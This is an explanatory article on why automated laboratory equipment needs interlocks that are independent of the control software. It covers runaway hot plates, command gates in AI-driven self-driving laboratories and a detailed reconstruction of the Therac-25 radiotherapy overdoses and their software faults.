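# Software in place of independent hardware interlocks in automated experimental equipment

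## What is an interlock, and when is it independent of the control software?

An interlock is a device or rule that prevents or stops an action unless a required condition holds. A centrifuge that will not spin with its lid open has one, and so does an X-ray cabinet whose beam shuts off when someone opens the door. Designers long built interlocks from switches, relays and locks. When a computer controls the machine, they often have the same software handle the interlocks, so a single fault can both create a danger and remove the protection against it. The best-documented case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Designers of automated laboratories must now decide whether to rely on software interlocks for ovens, pumps, lasers and robot arms.

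### Two jobs in one heating plate

The control function is what the equipment does to run the experiment. For example, the RCT digital, a heating plate from the German manufacturer IKA, has a 600-watt heater, a magnetic stirrer, a temperature probe that hangs in the liquid, and a port for a computer. A program sends the plate one short text command to set the temperature to 80 °C and another to start the heater, and the plate's processor warms the flask and holds it at that temperature.

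The safety function is what the equipment does to prevent harm when control fails. Here it means cutting the heater's power before something burns or bursts. A working thermostat also prevents fires, so the control and safety functions look alike until a part breaks. HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator, defines safety functions as those that keep a hazard from starting, or that detect its onset and then end it, bring the equipment to a safe state or limit the consequences. HSE wrote that guidance for major chemical sites, but most of it also applies to bench equipment, because many of the problems and solutions are the same at every scale and the main difference is the number of interlocks, according to *Automated Shut‐down Systems*, a chapter in a process-safety handbook for laboratories and pilot plants.

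Every safety function needs a sensor, logic that compares the sensor's reading with a limit and decides whether to act, and a final element that cuts off the energy or stops the motion. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) uses this division, which comes from the international standard for safety systems in the process industries. The logic can be a relay, a fixed circuit or a program, including one in a safety PLC, a programmable controller that its maker builds and certifies only for safety functions. HSE also counts the power and air supplies as part of this chain, and says the final element is often the least reliable part.

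In many recent hot plates, the processor switches the heater through a triac, a cheap solid-state switch. *Catching up with runaway hot plates* (Pickel, Mathews and Brown, 2019) explains that a triac commonly fails as a short circuit. Current then flows to the heater whatever the processor signals, and the plate climbs to its maximum temperature, even with the heat control turned off. A temperature limit in the plate's program can't protect against this fault, because the program can register the heat but can no longer switch the heater off. A part whose failure alone defeats the protection, as the triac's does here, is a single point of failure. When one fault disables control and protection together, or two protections at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

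On 2 April 2014, a hot plate at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee began heating by itself under a closed 250 ml flask of hexane, with its heat control off and only its stirrer control on. The laboratory was unattended. The flask exploded and the fire destroyed the fume hood. How often this kind of failure happens is unknown. Pickel and colleagues report a 2017 survey of safety professionals in which 21 of 25 respondents described 40 hot-plate events, 32 of them involving spontaneous or runaway heating. People with an incident to report were probably the most likely to answer, so the survey shows only that the problem recurs across institutions.

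### Kinds of interlock

A mechanical interlock uses a solid part to block an unsafe action. Lab Manager's *How Safe Is Your Lab Oven?* recommends oven doors that lock above a certain temperature and can be opened only after the chamber has cooled.

An electrical interlock interrupts a circuit. The IKA plate has one on its back panel, where the electronics send out a small test current and allow heating only while that current returns. The loop includes a safety contact thermometer, which opens a contact at a chosen temperature. If the thermometer breaks or its plug falls out, the current stops and so does the heating. For thermometers that lack the safety function, IKA prescribes a wire bridge across the pins in the plug, which closes the loop without checking the thermometer.

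Trapped-key interlocks enforce an order of steps. On an electric kiln in a ceramics laboratory, the same key operates the power switch and unlocks the door. The switch holds the key while the power is on and releases it when the power is turned off. If there is no spare key, nobody can open the door without first turning off the power, or restore the power without first locking the door and returning the key to the switch.

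An interlock that consists only of switches, relays, locks or fixed circuits is hardwired. A software interlock is a condition that a program checks before or during an action. The IKA plate has several, including "Error 5", which stops the heater if the probe shows no rise in temperature within a time that the user sets, from 1 to 30 minutes. Penn EHRS, the University of Pennsylvania's safety office, warns in an alert revised in April 2026 that a plate whose probe hangs in room air will keep heating past its target. A program can easily detect that the temperature hasn't risen over several minutes, which is awkward to do with relays, and this is a fair argument for software. But the check works only while the probe reads below 50 °C and is more than 5 degrees short of the target, and a user can disable it by setting the time to zero.

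The test-current loop is also fail-safe, unlike Error 5. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2024) defines a system as fail-safe if the failure of a component, signal or utility starts an action that returns the system to a safe condition. A broken wire in the loop acts as a stop command, whereas a shorted triac leaves the heater on. In *Malfunctioning Hot Plates*, a post to a chemical-safety mailing list, Palluzi (2025) says that most of today's hot plates have no true fail-safe mode because all their components are solid-state. This is one consultant's opinion, but the circuit analysis by Pickel and colleagues supports it for plates that rely on a triac alone.

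A safety layer trips when it shuts equipment down, and a reset allows the equipment to run again. HSE uses "interlock" more narrowly than most engineers do, to mean protection that blocks a dangerous command before it is carried out. HSE allows this kind of protection to clear itself. A trip acts after a reading has passed its limit, and HSE advises against trips that reset themselves without adequate justification, because whatever caused the trip may still be present. After most trips, the user of the IKA plate has to switch it off, let it cool and switch it on again.

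### Five tests of independence

A safety layer comprises the sensors, logic and shut-off devices that together carry out the safety functions. It is independent if it still works when the control software, its sensors or its computer fail. HSE describes independence as the ability to act alone, free of dependence on control systems or shared utilities and free of their influence. AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer* requires that neither the event that starts an accident nor any other protection can impair the layer, and adds conditions such as access security and the management of changes. Five questions turn these definitions into something that a laboratory can check against a wiring diagram:

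1. Does the safety layer have its own sensor? In a fire that Texas Tech University's *Safety Issues of Hotplate Heating Controls* describes, a faulty thermocouple let an oil bath overheat until the container broke and the oil ignited. A limit fed by that thermocouple would have received the same false reading.
2. Does it have its own logic? Penn EHRS points out that a plate's processor runs for as long as the plate is plugged in, and that a firmware glitch can start the heater with the switch off. A limit check in the same firmware shares the glitch.
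3. Does it have its own means of shutting off? The shorted triac is the reason for asking. HSE prefers a trip signal that acts directly on the final contactor, the heavy switch in the power line, without passing through programmable electronics on the way.
4. Does it fail to the safe state without the controller? With the computer dead, the layer should still trip, and the loss of its own power or sensor should cause a trip too.
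5. Can the controller neither change its limits nor reset it? If software can raise a limit, a fault in the software can raise it as well.

In one version of the heating plate, a script on the laboratory's computer reads the probe every second and sends a stop command above 120 °C. If the probe slips out of the flask, it reports 24 °C to both the control loop, which keeps heating, and the limit check, which never sends the stop command. If the triac shorts, the script sends the command but current keeps flowing. If the computer freezes, the script cannot send the command. IKA's watchdog timer partly addresses this last failure by switching off heating and stirring when the computer has sent nothing for a set time of 20 to 1,500 seconds. A slipped probe does not trigger the watchdog because the computer is still communicating.

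In the other version, the plate draws its power through a separate over-temperature cut-out. One such device, BriskHeat's *High Temperature Limit Controller*, has its own sensor on a three-metre lead, a socket for the heater or its controller, and a manual reset.

| Test | Limit in the control program | Separate over-temperature cut-out |
|---|---|---|
| Own sensor | No: it reads the control probe | Yes |
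| Own logic | No: it runs in the control program | Yes |
| Own means of shutting off | No: it relies on the plate's triac | Yes: it cuts the supply to the plate |
| Safe without the controller | No: a frozen computer sends no stop command | Yes, if its switch opens on loss of power and a broken sensor lead causes a trip |
| Limits and reset out of the controller's reach | No: any program with access can edit the limit | Yes, if it has no data link to the computer |

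An interlock with a yes in every row can still share a point of failure with the control system. If one clamp holds both sensors in the bath, one loose screw frees both, so the separate sensor adds little protection. Cutting all the power can also be unsafe. A box in the power cord stops the stirrer along with the heater, and HSE warns that in a reaction that gives off heat, loss of stirring reduces the cooling and can itself start a runaway. For such a reaction, it is better to cut only the heater.

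The IKA plate has a built-in safety layer with a second sensor in the plate and a relay that can break the heating circuit if the triac shorts. It also stops heating when the two plate sensors differ by more than 40 degrees. The user sets the safety limit with a screwdriver, and the published command list has a command to read that limit but none to change it. In its sales brochure *HEAT SAFELY*, IKA argues that only manual adjustment with a tool gives the full independence from the control circuit that the laboratory heating standard IEC 61010-2-010 requires.

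A laboratory can still undo some of this independence. One IKA command sets a "safety limit temperature" for the watchdog, and a programmer could easily mistake this fallback target for the limit set with the screw. In one of the plate's operating modes, which a computer can select, heating resumes by itself after a power interruption if it was on before. A laboratory that runs such a plate from a computer-switched socket lets its software turn a tripped plate off and on again, a reset that IKA leaves to the user.

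The limit also has to suit the liquid. IKA tells users to set it at least 25 degrees below the liquid's fire point, but ships the plate with the limit at its maximum, 370 °C. If the user never adjusts it, this independent safety layer will trip only long after any common solvent has boiled. This may be relevant to a report in the mailing-list thread that Palluzi was answering, in which two plates of a related IKA model had overheated a flask of solvent with the probe correctly in place and the target well below boiling. The person who reported it did not mention how the safety limits were set. Penn EHRS recommends that same model line for unattended heating because of its independent circuits, and tells its researchers to learn how to use them.

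### Where the software sits in a self-driving laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses, runs and interprets experiments in a loop. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) breaks the loop into steps: software translates an objective into operations; instruments and robots carry them out; the system collects measurements and device states; and the results inform the next decision.

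The instruments, such as the heating plate, are the bottom layer. The next layer is drivers, small programs that translate a general command into the one a particular device accepts. Engineers still write many of these by hand. *LAP* (2026) reports that one laboratory's control software, AlabOS, manages 28 devices of 16 types, and that each type needed its own hand-coded adapter. The third layer is scheduling software, which turns a proposed experiment into instrument commands, puts them in order and checks whether the laboratory can run them, including the state of the hardware interlocks, according to *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026). The top layer is the planner, often a language model, which decides what to do next.

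Many such systems contain a command gate, software that checks each command before it reaches the instrument. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that accepts only known commands with the required inputs and with values inside allowed ranges. It can block a planner's request for 900 °C, but it is still a software interlock and cannot protect against a shorted triac or a slipped probe. The system also lets an AI agent reset a device wherever engineers have reviewed and approved a reset command. This is convenient after a pipette jams, but if the command also clears a safety trip, the safety layer is no longer independent of the controller.

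Limits held in software can be changed for innocent reasons. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent use a chemical analyser in Toronto, with a cap of 20 sample injections that a researcher had approved. About 20 minutes later, the researcher wanted every sample measured. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the team bypassed the approval procedure and wrote a new cap of 30 directly into the campaign record. The cap governed the size of the experiment, a person decided to change it, and no harm resulted, but a temperature limit in the same record would have been just as easy to change.

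## How did the Therac-25 overdose its patients?

The Therac-25 was a medical linear accelerator, a machine that speeds up electrons and aims them at tumours. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, sold it from late 1982, and hospitals installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. In the three cases whose cause is known, the program allowed a beam it should have blocked, and no independent interlock stopped the beam.

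The fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Nobody held an official inquiry, according to *Medical Devices* (Leveson, 1995), a revision of the same account. Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits, according to *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994). AECL told Rose that the 1993 article was inaccurate in places, but declined to say where. The company kept the program secret, so outsiders know about the faults mainly from AECL's description to the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices.

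### The beam and the turntable

Electrons don't reach far into the body, so doctors use them directly only on fairly shallow tumours. For deeper ones, a radiotherapy machine fires the electrons at a target, which produces X-rays. The Therac-25 could deliver either electrons at energies from 5 to 25 million electron volts (MeV) or X-rays at 25 MeV only.

The raw beam is concentrated enough to destroy healthy tissue, so the machine must spread it before it reaches the patient. In electron mode, scanning magnets spread the beam. In X-ray mode, the X-rays pass through a flattener, a cone that evens out their intensity across the treatment area. The flattener absorbs so much radiation that X-ray mode needs about 100 times as much beam current as electron mode to deliver a comparable dose.

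A turntable carried these parts and rotated the right ones into the path of the beam. It also carried the ion chambers, the sensors that measure the dose. In a third position, called field light, a mirror and an ordinary lamp showed the operator where the beam would land.

| Turntable position | Parts in the path of the beam | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Electron | Scanning magnets, ion chamber for electrons | Low current, 5 to 25 MeV |
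| X-ray | Target, flattener, ion chamber for X-rays | About 100 times the current, 25 MeV |
| Field light | Mirror, no ion chamber | None |

The X-ray current is safe only when the target and the flattener are in its path. Every accelerator that combines the two modes in this way has this hazard. Makers traditionally guarded against it with electromechanical interlocks that prevented treatment unless the turntable was in the correct position.

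On the Therac-25, three microswitches sensed the turntable's position and reported it to the computer as a three-bit code. The switches were hardware, but the interlock was software, because it relied on the program to act on their signal. The same program moved the turntable, set the beam current and turned on the beam, so the turntable check failed the test of having its own logic, one of the five tests of independence.

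### From the Therac-6 to the Therac-25

AECL had built two earlier accelerators with a French company, CGR. The Therac-6 produced only X-rays, at 6 MeV, and the Therac-20 produced X-rays or electrons, at up to 20 MeV. Both were older CGR machines with a PDP-11 minicomputer added. Hospitals had already used the older machines without a computer, and adding one only made them more convenient. AECL and CGR kept the existing hardware interlocks. On the Therac-20, these included mechanical interlocks and circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam independently of the computer.

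The Therac-25 used the same kind of computer, but AECL designed it for computer control from the start. The company built a hardwired prototype in 1976 and had a fully computerised version ready for sale in late 1982. It decided not to duplicate all the older safety hardware, since the computer could monitor the machine as well as control it. Leveson and Turner link such decisions to the expense of hardware and to growing trust in software.

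The treatment unit still had an interlock system that cut its power after a hardware malfunction. The computer monitored this system and, depending on the fault, prevented, paused or suspended the treatment. A pause took only one keystroke to clear, but a suspension required a complete reset of the machine. The interlock system could not detect a fault in the program if the hardware was working normally.

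One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program, which dated back to 1972. AECL also took routines from the Therac-20 to handle electron mode, so code from a machine with independent interlocks now ran on one that relied largely on software. The company's quality assurance manager was apparently unaware of this reuse. He told a hospital that the Therac-20 and Therac-25 programs had grown independently from a common base.

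### Six overdoses

The table gives doses in rads, the unit hospitals used at the time. One hundred rads equal one gray, the modern unit. A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads to a small part of the body. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people who receive it.

| Date and place | Prescribed dose | Estimated dose | Console | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | Not reported | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | No printout | Lost a breast and the use of an arm; died in a road accident in 1990 |
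| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | Not reported | 13,000 to 17,000 | "H-tilt", "no dose", treatment pause | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November 1985 |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Not reported | No figure, but much lower than in the 1987 accident | Not reported | Skin ulcer and dead tissue; alive in 1993 with minor disability |
| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 180 | 16,500 to 25,000 | "Malfunction 54", 6 of 202 units delivered | Paralysis; died of complications of the overdose after five months |
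| 11 April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Not reported | 25,000 in AECL's later reproduction of the fault | "Malfunction 54" | Brain injury; died of the overdose after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 86 | 8,000 to 10,000 | No dose shown for the treatment, then "flatness" | Chest burn; died in April 1987 of complications of the overdose, while terminally ill with cancer |

All the dose figures are rough. The Marietta estimate comes from the hospital physicist, who thought it would have taken at least 8,000 rads to cause the injury. For the Tyler and 1987 Yakima accidents, investigators recreated the fault and measured the beam. But when several clinics simulated the faults, the total dose varied enormously between machines. The software started each machine at a very different pulse rate, so the number of pulses delivered before the beam shut off also varied.

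Leveson and Turner attribute three deaths to the overdoses. Two were in Tyler, where the first patient died after radiation had damaged his spinal cord, and the second patient's autopsy found an acute radiation injury to the brain. The third death is less clear-cut, because the man treated in Yakima in 1987 already had terminal cancer. Leveson and Turner write that he died of complications related to the overdose, while Rose blames both these complications and the cancer. His family sued on the grounds that the overdose had shortened his life and caused unnecessary pain, and the parties settled out of court.

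The other three patients did not die of their overdoses. According to her autopsy, the Hamilton patient died of her cancer, but would have needed a total hip replacement because of the radiation had she lived. The Marietta patient, Katie Yarborough, lived for five more years with a paralysed arm and died when a truck hit her car. Popular accounts often get this wrong. For example, Create Digital, an engineering magazine, counts four deaths and describes the overdoses in Georgia and Ontario as fatal.

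### The Tyler fault: an edit that the program missed

On 21 March 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment after surgeons removed a tumour from his back. He was due to receive 180 rads of 22 MeV electrons over an area of 10 by 17 cm. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, the mode most patients needed, then noticed she should have typed "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to keep the other entries. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready, so she turned it on.

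The machine soon stopped and displayed a treatment pause. Pauses were common and, in the operator's experience, had never harmed anyone, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had just felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to fetch help when the second burst hit his arm. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

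Three weeks later, the same operator made and corrected the same typing error while entering the prescription for a man with skin cancer on his face. The intercom was working again, and she heard him moaning and ran into the room. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with her to repeat exactly what she had done. They eventually found that the overdose depended on how fast she edited the prescription. Hager needed practice before he could type quickly enough to cause it at will.

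The overdoses resulted from how the program's tasks shared data. Several tasks ran at the same time and exchanged information through shared variables, which are places in memory that more than one task can read or change. The program did not properly synchronise their use of these variables. Such a program can have a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which two tasks happen to act.

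When the operator chose a mode and an energy, a task called the keyboard handler stored them in a two-byte shared variable. Another task, Hand, read one byte and moved the turntable to match. A routine called Datent ("data entry") read the other byte, looked up the corresponding beam settings in a table and sent them to the machine. The turntable position and the beam settings both depended on the operator's entry, but the program could read that entry at a different time for each. It apparently did not check that the position matched the settings.

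After sending the beam settings, Datent called a routine named Magnet to set the bending magnets, which steer the beam inside the accelerator. This took about 8 seconds, because there were several magnets and the program had to wait after setting each one. The programmer had allowed for edits during this time. The waiting routine, Ptime, was supposed to look for them, so that Datent could start again with the new mode. But Ptime looked only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its own first run. In simplified form, the code worked like this:

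```
Datent:
    if the operator has entered a mode and energy:
        look up the beam settings and send them out
        call Magnet                       (about 8 seconds)
        if Magnet reports an edit: start again later
    if data entry is marked complete: go on to Set-Up Test

Magnet:
    magnet_flag = 1
    for each bending magnet:
        set the magnet
        call Ptime
        if Ptime reports an edit: report it to Datent and stop

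Ptime:
    until the delay is over:
        if magnet_flag = 1 and the mode or energy has changed:
            report an edit and stop
    magnet_flag = 0                       (the fault)
```

The flag should have stayed at 1 until Magnet had set the last magnet. Because Ptime cleared it after the first, the program ignored edits for the rest of the 8 seconds. In Tyler, the sequence was as follows:

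1. The operator typed "x" and moved down to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard handler stored X-ray mode and marked data entry as complete.
2. Datent read X-ray mode, sent out the settings for the high X-ray current and called Magnet.
3. Magnet set the first bending magnet. Ptime found no edit, waited and cleared the flag.
4. While Magnet was setting the remaining magnets, the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line. The keyboard handler stored electron mode and the screen displayed it, but Ptime was no longer looking for edits.
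5. Hand read electron mode and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. Magnet finished without reporting an edit. Datent found data entry marked as complete and went on to Set-Up Test, the next phase, so it never read the new mode.
7. The operator turned on the beam, and the accelerator fired with X-ray settings through the electron position.

The completion mark in step 6 was a separate fault. It meant only that the cursor had reached the command line at some point, and it stayed in place when the operator moved back up to edit. AECL had to correct both faults. Leveson and Turner warn that AECL's description leaves some questions unanswered, such as why slower edits were safe. After 8 seconds Datent had finished, so it would not have read a new mode then either.

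In the accident, the turntable was in the correct position for the treatment on the screen, but the beam settings were wrong. Accounts often put the turntable in the wrong place. Create Digital, for example, says that a quick switch to electron mode left it out of position. A separate switch that compared the turntable with the operator's prescription would have let the beam come on, because the two agreed. To catch this fault, an interlock had to check the turntable against the actual beam settings or measure the beam itself.

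The Therac-25 had a limit on beam strength, but it acted too slowly. The ion chambers measured each pulse of radiation, and the machine shut off the high voltage only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. Later simulations of the first Tyler accident gave doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescription, over an area about 1 cm across. After the shutdown, the operator could fire the beam again with one keystroke. The radiation also exceeded what the chambers could measure, so the console reported a dose that was far too low.

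### The Yakima fault: a counter that returned to zero

On 17 January 1987, a man at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital was due to receive 86 rads: two exposures of 4 and 3 rads to check his position on film, then an X-ray treatment of 79 rads. After the film exposures, the operator went into the room and turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the alignment. The operator then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to the X-ray position. It is unclear from the records whether he gave the command from a hand control in the room or from the console.

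The console showed that the beam was ready, and the operator turned it on. After 5 or 6 seconds the machine paused without displaying a dose, and he pressed the key to proceed. It paused again, and the patient reported a burning feeling in his chest. The turntable was still in the field-light position. The accelerator had fired its full 25 MeV beam, without a target or scanning, onto the mirror, which scattered it. That position has no ion chamber, so nothing measured the dose, and the console still showed only the 7 rads from the two film exposures.

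The program was supposed to prevent treatment when the turntable was in the wrong position. While waiting for everything to be ready for a treatment, the routine Set-Up Test ran several hundred times. On each pass it changed a shared variable called Class3. Another task, the housekeeper, read Class3 and checked the turntable if the value was not zero. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the housekeeper set a fault bit, and Set-Up Test did not allow treatment while that bit was set.

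Set-Up Test added 1 to Class3 on every pass. Class3 was one byte long, and a byte can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 gave 0. Storing a fixed value such as 1 in Class3 would have prevented this.

```
Set-Up Test:                              (runs several hundred times)
    Class3 = Class3 + 1                   (255 + 1 gives 0)
    if no fault bit is set: allow the treatment
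    otherwise: run again

Housekeeper:                              (runs at the same time)
    if Class3 is not 0:
        if the turntable is in the wrong position: set the fault bit
```

On every 256th pass, Class3 was therefore zero and the housekeeper skipped the turntable check. According to Leveson and Turner, the operator gave the "set" command at one of those moments, so the program found no turntable fault and allowed the treatment. Something must also have cleared the fault bit from the previous pass, but the published description doesn't explain this step.

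The timing helps explain why the fault stayed hidden. The program started its main tasks every 0.1 seconds. If Set-Up Test ran once each cycle, the check lapsed for about a tenth of a second every 26 seconds. The lapse did harm only if the turntable was in the wrong position and the operator gave the command at that instant. A tester who tried the interlock a few dozen times would probably have seen it work every time.

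AECL's engineers spent a week checking the hardware before they looked at the program and found the counter. Meanwhile, the hospital's physicist placed film in the beam and made two exposures with the turntable in the field-light position. The result appeared to match the film that the operator had forgotten to remove from under the patient. AECL measured about 4,000 to 5,000 rads for one such exposure. The patient had probably received two, totaling around 100 times his prescribed dose.

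The Tyler and Yakima faults were in different parts of the program, so correcting one would not have corrected the other. In Tyler, the program set the beam wrongly and had no check to detect the error, while in Yakima it had a check but skipped it. A hardwired interlock that blocked the beam whenever the turntable was in the field-light position would have prevented the Yakima overdose, but not the ones in Tyler. After the Yakima accident, the FDA concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation, and it required a hardware interlock on the turntable as well as corrections to the program.

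### Three overdoses without an established cause

Nobody has established what caused the overdoses in Marietta and Hamilton or the first one in Yakima. The Therac-25 kept no log of what its program did, and AECL later told hospitals that the computer had too little memory for one. The remaining evidence is the injuries, the operators' recollections and a few console messages.

The Marietta accident most resembles those in Tyler. Yarborough was receiving 10 MeV electrons near her collarbone when she felt intense heat. Two weeks later she had a red mark the size of a small coin on her chest and a larger one on her back. The marks suggested to the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, that an electron beam had passed through her body. The first Tyler patient's injury was about the same size. Still asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading them, and its engineers told him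 it could not. Rose reports that he had also tried to recreate the accident that night, but the machine shut off the beam whenever he changed part of the prescription.

AECL's quality control manager testified that the company had found a problem with the cursor-up key at Marietta and another clinic in early 1985, and again that summer. The problem had appeared in the machine's service mode, and each time AECL believed it had solved it. The operator in Tyler used the same key. But no record survives of what the operator in Marietta typed, and Leveson and Turner see no way to determine whether the problem was related to the later accidents.

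Hamilton looks more like the 1987 accident in Yakima. The machine shut down after five seconds and reported that it had delivered no dose, as one would expect with the turntable in the field-light position. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the same thing happened each time, for five attempts in all. If each attempt delivered an equal share of the estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads, the patient received about 2,600 to 3,400 rads per attempt. That is somewhat less than the 4,000 to 5,000 rads that AECL measured after the Yakima accident, but the dose varied so much between machines that the difference is only weak evidence against the similarity.

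AECL had blamed the Hamilton overdose on a faulty microswitch, although it could not reproduce the failure and its tests of the switch were inconclusive. It redesigned the position sensing so that no single switch failure would cause harm. This may have been an improvement, but it did not change the counter. According to Leveson, the Hamilton clinic had further trouble with its turntable and eventually fitted its own independent position interlock. In January 1987, after a call with AECL about the Yakima accident, Ed Miller of the FDA noted that the same situation had "probably" occurred in Hamilton.

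Both Yakima patients developed striped burns. The second patient's stripes matched the slots in the tray that held the shielding blocks in the beam. Nobody could make the same comparison for the first patient, whose burn was on her hip, because the hospital had thrown away the blocks and trays from her treatment before anyone recognised that her reaction was abnormal. Her dose was also much lower than the second patient's, which the counter fault alone does not explain.

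Rose states as fact that the counter caused the Hamilton accident and both Yakima accidents. Leveson and Turner regard the link to Hamilton as speculation and add that other race conditions or errors could have been responsible. Their caution is better supported, because the resemblance makes the counter the most likely cause at Hamilton but doesn't rule out a fault that nobody has found.

### The same fault in the Therac-20

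After the Tyler accidents, hospitals with the older Therac-20 began to ask whether their machines could fail in the same way. One was a radiation therapy centre at the University of Chicago that used its Therac-20 to teach students. Its physicist, Frank Borger, tried to reproduce the Tyler fault and at first could not.

Two months later Borger found the connection. Since the centre acquired the machine, fuses had blown and circuit breakers had tripped whenever a new class of students started using it. This could happen three times a week and then stop for months. Borger realised that beginners make many kinds of mistakes at the console and correct them in unusual ways. He experimented with different sequences of edits, found that some coincided with blown fuses, and traced these to the fault that had caused the overdoses in Tyler. He told the FDA, which notified other users of the Therac-20.

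On the Therac-20, the fault was only a nuisance. The program could set the beam wrongly, as on the Therac-25, but the independent circuits that monitored the scanning kept the beam from turning on. Leveson and Turner report no injuries from the fault on any of these machines.

Accident history rarely offers a comparison this close to an experiment. Two machines had the same software fault, people at both consoles made edits that triggered it, and the machine with independent interlocks did not fire. The comparison is good evidence that a hardwired interlock can guard against a fault its designers never imagined. The scanning circuits only had to detect that the beam would not be spread properly, whatever the reason, so their designers did not have to foresee a race condition.

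The comparison is limited, though, because the machines differed in more than their interlocks. The Therac-20 had a different accelerator and a lower maximum energy, and hospitals had used its underlying design before anyone added a computer. Leveson and Turner do not say how many patients it treated or how often the fault occurred during treatment, so one can't calculate how much the interlocks reduced the risk. The comparison also covers only the Tyler fault. Nobody reported the Yakima counter fault in the Therac-20, so there is no evidence of whether its mechanical interlocks would have protected patients from it.

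The Therac-20's interlocks also hid the software fault. Each blown fuse in Chicago was a sign of a problem in the program, but the machine remained safe, and nobody found the cause until people had died in Texas. Meanwhile, AECL had reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25. The Therac-20's clean record depended on its interlocks as well as its software, so it was not evidence that the software would be safe on its own.

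A test in Yakima in the autumn of 1987 avoided comparing two different machines. By then AECL had added safety hardware to the Therac-25, including a monitor that measured each pulse of radiation and could shut down the beam independently of the software. According to Rose, the hospital's physicist, David Judd, and an AECL representative tried to cause another accident, using a block of hard plastic in place of a patient. They disconnected the other safety mechanisms one at a time, reactivated the cursor-up key and reloaded the old software, but the monitor still shut the machine down.

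This is stronger evidence than the Therac-20 comparison in one respect, because the machine and software were the same and only the protection had changed. But it comes from a magazine article, without measurements, and the two men could try only the faults they knew about. The monitor also had to detect a pulse before it could act. Leveson and Turner describe the new circuit as stopping the beam after one dangerous pulse, so it could shorten an overdose but the patient would still receive the first pulse.

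## Why did the operators and the manufacturer miss the faults?

Ten months passed between the first known overdose, in Marietta, and the discovery of the first software fault. AECL found the second fault about nine months later. During that time the console showed doses far below what patients had received, so operators had little reason to stop. AECL relied on risk calculations that left out errors in the program, and it told hospitals little about accidents elsewhere.

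### What the console showed

Before each treatment, the operator set the radiation field size, machine angle and accessories by hand, then left the shielded room and typed the same values into a terminal, along with the prescription. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, the program compared the two sets of values and displayed "verified" if they matched. The message did not mean that the beam was right for the patient, and in Tyler it appeared just before the first overdose.

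Operators had complained that the typing took too long. Before AECL installed the first machine, it changed the program so that pressing return copied the values already set in the room. This saved time but weakened the check, because the copied values always matched the ones in the room.

Once the beam was on, the console's dose reading came from the ion chambers. An ion chamber is a thin layer of gas between two electrodes. Radiation splits the gas into charged particles, and the electrodes collect the charge, which normally rises in step with the dose. In a very intense pulse, many of the particles recombine before they reach the electrodes, so the chamber reads low, an effect called saturation. *Navigating the straits* (2024), a review of proton therapy at very high dose rates, gives calculated figures for an idealised chamber, which collects 99.9% of the charge when each pulse delivers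 0.1 milligray, 94% at 10 milligray and 62% at 100 milligray.

The Therac-25's pulses in Tyler were probably much stronger than 100 milligray. At that strength, the machine would have had to fire 1,650 pulses in less than a second to deliver even the lower estimate of 16,500 rads (165 gray). Medical accelerators usually fire a few hundred at most in that time.

The console in Tyler counted the dose in monitor units. The patient's prescription of 180 rads came to 202 units, and the console showed that he had received 6, or about 5 rads. The low total also hid a high rate, because the beam was on for only about 0.3 seconds. Six units in that time is equivalent to 1,200 a minute, whereas a sample screen that Leveson and Turner reproduce has a prescribed rate of 200 a minute. That screen gave the time in hundredths of a minute, or steps of 0.6 seconds, so an operator could not have worked out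 the rate from it. The machine needed three high readings in a row to shut down, and it probably did so because a saturated chamber can still give a strong signal for each pulse.

The "no dose" reading in Hamilton probably had a different cause. The accident's resemblance to the one at Yakima in 1987 suggests that the turntable was in the field-light position. If so, there was no ion chamber in the beam to saturate. The console displayed the same reading when there was no sensor in the beam as when there was no radiation.

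A second sensor of the same type might not have helped. After the second Tyler accident, Hager measured the faulty beam with an ion chamber and got about 804 rads, then realised that this chamber had saturated too. When he extended its range, he found a dose above 4,000 rads, and AECL later measured 25,000. Two ion chambers in the same beam can therefore both saturate, a common-cause failure, even if they share no wiring.

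Saturation is still a problem where beams are very intense. In the *Proceedings to the 59th Annual Conference of the Particle Therapy Cooperative Group* (2021), Weber, Schuy and colleagues report that saturated monitors in carbon-ion beams led to overdoses of 10% or more. *Ultra-high dose rate FLASH irradiator at the radiological research accelerator facility* (2022) describes a research irradiator with a mode so intense that its built-in chamber is useless. Its operators know this and are developing another monitor. After one of the Therac-25 accidents, FDA staff noted that the machine's program gave no warning when its chambers were beyond their limits.

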